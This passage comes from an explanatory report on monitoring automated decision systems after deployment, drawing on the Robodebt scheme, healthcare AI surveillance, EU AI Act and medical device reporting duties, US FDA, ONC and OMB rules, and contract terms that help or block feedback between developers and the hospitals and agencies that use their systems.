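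Some officials who should have known said they didn't. The manager of the appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read the 2014 advice, and that her branch of 400 people couldn't read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions a year for each member of the branch, though too many for one person. Nobody needed to study them all, because a clerk could have recorded, for every lost case, whether the tribunal had objected to the facts or to the method.

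In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Several people took their own lives while the department was pursuing them for false debts. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* repeats the Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

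Correcting one person's debt at a time was single-loop learning at best. The tribunal had raised the double-loop question of whether averaging could prove a debt at all, but the department had no procedure that required anyone to answer it. Several of the Commission's 56 recommendations are meant to stop officials from ignoring such rulings, and the Australian Government has accepted all 56, at least in principle. In March 2026 the MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on how public servants use automated decisions, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

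### What appeals can reveal

An appeal is a form of outcome feedback that health care mostly lacks. The person affected starts it, an independent reviewer examines the evidence, and the ruling gives reasons. Unlike a single patient's recovery, a single ruling that a method is unlawful can be strong evidence about every case decided by that method. A benefits office could therefore require itself, after one such ruling by a tribunal, to either appeal within a fixed time or stop using the method.

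Appeals are a poor way to measure how often a system is wrong, because most people don't appeal. The 424 rulings amount to about one for every 900 people the government wrongly took money from. An official who counted every unchallenged debt as correct would have reported an error rate of about 0.1%. Counting only the appeals could overstate the error rate, since people with strong cases may be more likely to bring them. The people least able to appeal, such as those who are ill or can't find old payslips, may also be the ones a wrong decision hurts most.

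The remedy is the randomised audit described earlier. If the department had picked 100 debts at random in 2016, obtained the payslips itself and recalculated them, it would have known the error rate to within about 10 percentage points. This would have taken a small team a few weeks, and it wouldn't have depended on recipients being able to challenge their debts.

### Whether small organisations can afford to monitor

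A benefits department can afford an audit of 100 cases. A 50-bed hospital may have no data scientist, and IHI judges that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Keyes and colleagues, whose hospital has plenty of both, also name cost as an obstacle for systems with fewer resources.

One response is to monitor less. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes concentrating surveillance on AI devices whose output is unpredictable and which could seriously harm patients. Setting priorities by potential harm makes sense, but predictability is a less reliable guide if it means that the same input always gives the same output. Robodebt's arithmetic was predictable in this sense, and it still produced wrong debts. A fixed risk score is also predictable, but it can fail when the patient population changes.

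Another response is to share the work. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track drift and stability, while the organisations that use the product check that it is safe in their own workflow. Developers can spread their monitoring costs over many customers. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* calls for funding and expertise in regional imaging networks and health boards as well as in individual hospitals. In the United States, Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* describes the CHAI coalition's plans for a national registry of models with common metrics. Its 11 founding members include Kaiser Permanente and the Cleveland Clinic, so their results may be a poor guide to how a model performs in a small rural hospital.

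*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes another way to reduce the work of monitoring. A hospital may use a language model for dozens of tasks, and the paper recommends monitoring the abilities those tasks share, such as summarising, instead of each task separately. If hospitals logged their use in a standard way, they could compare results without exchanging data or models. This approach would help with faults in the model itself, but it would have missed most of the problems at Stanford, where 17 of the 19 disagreements over missed patients came from the criteria, the records, the timing or the doctors.

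Sharing data helps small hospitals more by speeding up detection than by saving money. The small hospital in the earlier example needed about four months to detect a rise in events, even with a good chart. Twenty such hospitals pooling their data could detect it in about a week, plus the label delay, if the change affected them all. Few systems currently exist for this. Price notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that even when a health system notices a problem with its AI, it has no obvious way to tell others.

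A shared service can't detect everything, because some faults occur at only one site. If one hospital's laboratory starts sending its results an hour late, the pooled figures will barely change. Small organisations don't have the resources to keep statistical charts for every model, but they can carry out the rest of the plan. A named owner, a weekly count of alerts, a review of 20 patient charts a quarter and the authority to switch the system off would take a few hours a month. A hospital without that time can't run the system safely, even if the vendor charges very little for it.

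## Laws and contracts that require information to be passed on

A hospital that finds a fault in its sepsis alert can switch the alert off, but only the developer can repair the model or warn every other hospital that uses it. The developer may already know from other customers that the alert works badly after surgery, while this hospital is still reviewing 20 charts a quarter to find out. Laws and contracts determine whether they have to tell each other. Most of the legal duties are to tell developers and regulators about serious harm, and very few are to send results back to the hospitals.

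### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems, which it calls providers, and the service organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes two routes into the high-risk category. The first is for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, which include many medical devices. The second is a list of sensitive uses, such as assessing emergency calls, prioritising dispatch and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits.

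Article 26 requires the service organisation to monitor the system as the developer's instructions describe and, "where relevant", inform the developer. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the developer and the national authority without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the developer and then to the authority.

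A hospital could comply with all of these requirements without checking how its patients fared. If most alerts after surgery are false but nobody has counted them, the hospital has nothing to report. The developer can partly fix this problem because its instructions define the monitoring. It could use them to ask each hospital to review 50 patients with an alert and 50 without one every quarter, and to send back the final diagnoses.

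*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the service organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is easily long enough to find out whether a patient had sepsis. But a cancer missed at screening may come to light three years later, and a child protection score like Allegheny County's predicts events up to two years ahead. A service that deletes its logs after six months will no longer have a record of the system's advice when these outcomes become known. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which a regulator could interpret as long enough for the outcome to become known, but six months is the only figure the Act gives.

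Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, meaning the developer must actively and systematically gather and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Service organisations may supply data, but Article 72 doesn't require them to do so or require the developer to share its findings with them. Under Article 20, a developer that corrects a system because it breaks the Act's requirements must inform the organisations using it. If the developer finds that a system meets the requirements but performs worse for some patients, its duty to tell those organisations is much less clear.

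Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably contributed to the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it, or 10 days for a death. For AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already deals with harm to patients.

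These deadlines run from the day the developer learns of the incident, so no deadline applies to incidents it never learns of, however many there are. Suppose dispatch software gives a low priority to a caller who dies in hospital two days later. The ambulance service won't know about the death unless the hospital tells it, and the developer won't know unless the ambulance service connects the death to the low priority.

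### When the duties begin

Service organisations don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as dispatch and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Some duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. Khan and Saeed explain that the Commission can now limit specific requirements where the law for that type of product gives equivalent protection.

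The supporting documents are also late or unsettled. The 2024 text required the Commission to issue a template for developers' monitoring plans by February 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the binding template with guidance. It had published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025. In September 2026, Khan and Saeed described the guidance and technical standards as still evolving, so developers who start their monitoring plans now may have to revise them.

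### What medical device law already requires

Hospitals that use AI medical devices already have some of the protection due in 2028, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use. Cuocolo and colleagues explain how the regulation's monitoring duties fit together. Article 83 requires a monitoring system proportionate to the device's risk. Manufacturers must report serious incidents under Article 87, look for trends in less serious ones under Article 88, and investigate serious incidents under Article 89. They must also collect clinical data to confirm that the device remains safe and works as intended.

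Article 87 normally allows 15 days for a report, but only 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

The duty to detect trends matters most for decision support, since much of the harm from a poor alert is minor and frequent. One unnecessary course of antibiotics isn't a serious incident, but a sharp rise in them could reveal a failing model. To detect the rise, the manufacturer needs reports of individual cases and the number of patients the system scored. The regulation puts the formal duty on manufacturers and leaves it to each country to encourage clinicians to report, though some countries require it.

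When a manufacturer corrects a device for safety reasons, it must send users a field safety notice without delay. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer also writes a periodic report summarizing its monitoring findings. This report goes to the independent body that certifies the device. Hospitals don't routinely receive it, although it would help them judge their own results.

### What radiologists have asked for

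Cuocolo and colleagues report that the European Society of Radiology tried to fill this gap. Two experts drafted 13 recommendations, and 14 panellists voted on them in two rounds. A recommendation passed if at least 75% of the panel agreed with it. Eight passed in the first round, and four more after revision.

The panel first agreed that radiologists and their colleagues don't know enough about their own duties. In a survey of the society's members, only 29% of those who used AI devices said they were familiar with the device regulation and post-market monitoring, compared with 10% of those who didn't use them. Even when the law sets a short deadline, a radiologist is unlikely to report a missed bleed if she doesn't know she should.

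The panel also wants institutions to collect the data, preferably with a partly automated system and dedicated staff. Some vendors currently rely on doctors to send in performance data voluntarily. Such reports have the same gaps as the voluntary ratings of the Brussels language model.

The most important recommendation is that every organisation using a device should be able to obtain pooled data on how it performs, in a form that complies with data protection law. The panel also wants developers to review the data every 6 to 12 months and present the results to their users, and to publish the accuracy they expected with its margin of error.

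Pooling figures from many hospitals helps show whether a problem lies in the product. Suppose a developer's tests found that its software misses 8% of brain bleeds, and one hospital then finds that it missed 12 of 100. Chance alone would produce 12 or more misses about one time in ten, so the hospital can't tell from its own figures whether anything is wrong. If 40 other hospitals with 100 bleeds each also have an average miss rate of 12%, the product is performing worse overall than it did in the tests, and the developer needs to act. If their average is 8%, the extra misses are due to chance or to something local, such as a new scanner.

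These recommendations aren't law. The panellists came from the society's own committees, so the vote shows what informed radiologists want, but not what developers could provide at a reasonable cost. Pooled data would also have the same problems as the original labels, which might, for example, record whether radiologists agreed with the software instead of what happened to patients.

### Device reports and update plans in the United States

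Under the FDA's device reporting rules, an American hospital that learns a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same period. The manufacturer has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, or five working days if it must act quickly to prevent substantial harm.

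As in Europe, somebody first has to suspect the device. These rules also don't cover some decision-support software, because federal law doesn't treat it as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A hospital can send the developer of such software a complaint, but it has no device report to file.

Plans for monitoring also seem to be rare. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found surveillance plans for 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools. Some of the other developers may have unpublished plans, but hospitals can't rely on those without seeing them.

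Since the end of 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve future updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each version must pass, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the developer can release updates that follow it without a new application. The FDA's guidance recommends that the developer also describe how it will inform users of each update.

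These plans give developers a strong reason to seek outcomes, because developers need labelled cases to test each update. But the plans don't oblige hospitals to supply those cases, and the tests can be misleading if treatment has changed the outcomes. The retrained model in the earlier example would pass a calibration test on the new records but would stop raising alerts for patients who needed them. A plan for updating such a model should therefore include data from a holdout or another way of estimating the untreated risk.

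### The feedback function in health records software

Other American rules apply to the electronic records software that displays many of the alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having it.

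The certification rule in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires software to let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" advice, such as a vaccination reminder that follows a published guideline. The software must be able to export the advice, the action taken, the user's comments and identity, the date and the location. This export is a useful start on the linked record described earlier, but it has no field for the patient's outcome. The rule doesn't require access for anyone beyond a limited group of identified users, so the developer may never see the data.

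The feedback requirement has never covered "predictive" advice, meaning advice from models that have learned from data, including most sepsis scores. Developers instead had to provide a model card for the predictive tools they supplied with the software. This list of facts included how often they checked the model's accuracy and fairness, how often they updated it, and whether anyone had studied its effect on patients' outcomes. They could mark some entries as unavailable, including the outcome studies, the update schedule and the model's accuracy on local data.

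In December 2025 ASTP/ONC proposed removing or revising much of its certification programme in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5. Among other changes, the proposal would abolish the model cards. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

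ONC has issued the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which was due for publication on 28 October. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January. ONC removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still abolished the model cards. The rule also removes the requirement for developers to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools. The feedback function for evidence-based advice remains, renumbered as § 170.315(b)(11)(ii)(B), according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

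ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users hadn't engaged with the decision-support information. That is believable, since clinicians are unlikely to read a model card while treating patients. But the people who choose and monitor the software might read it, and they have lost a standard source of information about how the developer checks its model. It is odd that the software must collect comments on a vaccination reminder, whose logic a hospital can read for itself, but not on a predictive score, whose errors are much harder to find.

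### Federal agencies outside health care

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as whether someone keeps a federal benefit.

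An agency must test a high-impact AI system before using it, assess its likely effects, train the staff who operate it, and monitor it for harm and falling performance. It must also seek feedback from users and the public. People affected by a decision should, where appropriate, be able to get a timely human review and appeal the decision without unnecessary burden. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

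These rules would have addressed two of Robodebt's faults by giving people a human review and requiring the agency to look for harm. But the memorandum doesn't require anyone to report successful appeals to the team that monitors the system or to its developer. An agency could run a fair appeals process and still repeat the same error in case after case, as the Australian department did. The simple record of lost cases suggested for Robodebt, with the model version added, would help here too.

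The memorandum binds only federal agencies. Counties and states make most American decisions about child protection and bail, so the memorandum doesn't help a screener in Allegheny County.

### Contract terms that block or support feedback

Where no law requires information to be passed on, a hospital gets only what its contract provides. HTI-5 makes these contracts more important, because many of the requirements it abolished will now depend on contracts and market expectations, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out. The table gives invented examples of contract terms for a sepsis alert.

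| Term | Version that blocks feedback | Version that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The vendor keeps the scores and sends a monthly total | The hospital can export every score with its inputs, time and model version |
| Confidentiality | The hospital may not disclose how the product performs | The hospital may share results with regulators, safety organisations and other customers |
| Updates | The vendor may change the model at any time | The vendor gives 30 days' notice and a copy to test on past cases |
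| Liability | The hospital bears every loss that follows from the advice | Each side answers for failures it could have prevented, and reporting a fault isn't an admission of blame |

The hospital needs access to the scores, and the developer needs access to the outcomes, with limits on what it may do with them. Those limits can stop feedback. A companion OMB memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires federal contracts to ban vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial products without the agency's explicit consent. This protects the public's data, but it also prevents outcomes from improving the vendor's general product unless the agency agrees. A hospital's contract could let the vendor use outcomes to check the model and leave their use in training to a separate negotiation.

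Confidentiality clauses are most harmful when every customer has the same one, because twenty hospitals could each find the same fault and each believe that no other hospital had. American law generally bars developers of certified health records software from stopping customers discussing its usability, its security or their experiences with it. This rule doesn't cover every AI vendor, so a hospital should also negotiate the right to publish its own results.

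Notice of updates matters because staff who have adapted to the old version can make worse decisions with a new one, even if it is more accurate. A hospital can run the comparison described earlier only if it has the new version before the switch and can keep the old one in the meantime.

The developer may have the same problem with its own suppliers. Many medical tools rely on a general-purpose language model from another company, which can retrain the model without the hospital or the developer doing anything. The AI Act requires that company to give the developer the information it needs, but Khan and Saeed warn that the developer may have no contractual way to enforce this, especially against a company outside the EU. They recommend making the documentation a condition of purchase. The developer should also ask for notice of changes then, since it can't warn hospitals about an update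 it doesn't know about.

Liability rules affect whether anyone wants to know about faults. If the hospital bears every loss, the vendor has little financial reason to search for errors. If the vendor becomes liable only once it knows of a fault, it has a reason not to ask for outcomes. Holding the vendor liable for a defective product whether or not it knew of the defect removes that reason. The EU's new Product Liability Directive largely takes this approach to software sold from 9 December 2026, and a vendor can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured patient.

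A small hospital may be unable to change a large vendor's standard contract. Hospitals that buy together have more bargaining power and could insist on the same terms for data and updates. Their contracts would then give them some of the pooled results that the radiologists want the law to guarantee.

### Who has to tell whom

The table lists the main duties. Those under the AI Act begin on the dates given above.

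| Regime | Sender | Recipient | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Service organisation | Developer, then national authority | Serious incident | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Service organisation | Developer and national authority | Danger found in normal use | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developer | National authority | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
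| EU device law | Manufacturer | National authority | Serious incident | 15 days, with shorter limits of 10 and 2 |
| EU device law | Manufacturer | Users | Safety correction | Without delay |
| FDA device reporting | Hospital | Manufacturer, and the FDA if the patient died | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| FDA device reporting | Manufacturer | FDA | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent |
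| FDA update plan | Developer | Users | Changes in the new version | As the plan provides |
| US records certification | Operator, through the software | Identified users who can export the data | Feedback on evidence-based advice | None |
| US federal high-impact AI | Agency | Person affected | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | "Timely" |

Each regime leaves out a link that the developer or the service organisation needs:

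| Regime | Missing link |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Service organisations have no general duty to send ordinary outcomes, and no right to pooled results |
| EU device law | Hospitals receive safety notices but not the performance data behind the periodic reports |
| FDA device reporting | Nobody reports harm that they haven't connected to the software |
| FDA update plans | The developer needs outcomes to test an update, but hospitals don't have to provide them |
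| US records certification | The feedback function leaves out predictive models and patients' outcomes |
| US federal high-impact AI | Successful appeals don't have to reach the people who monitor or build the system |
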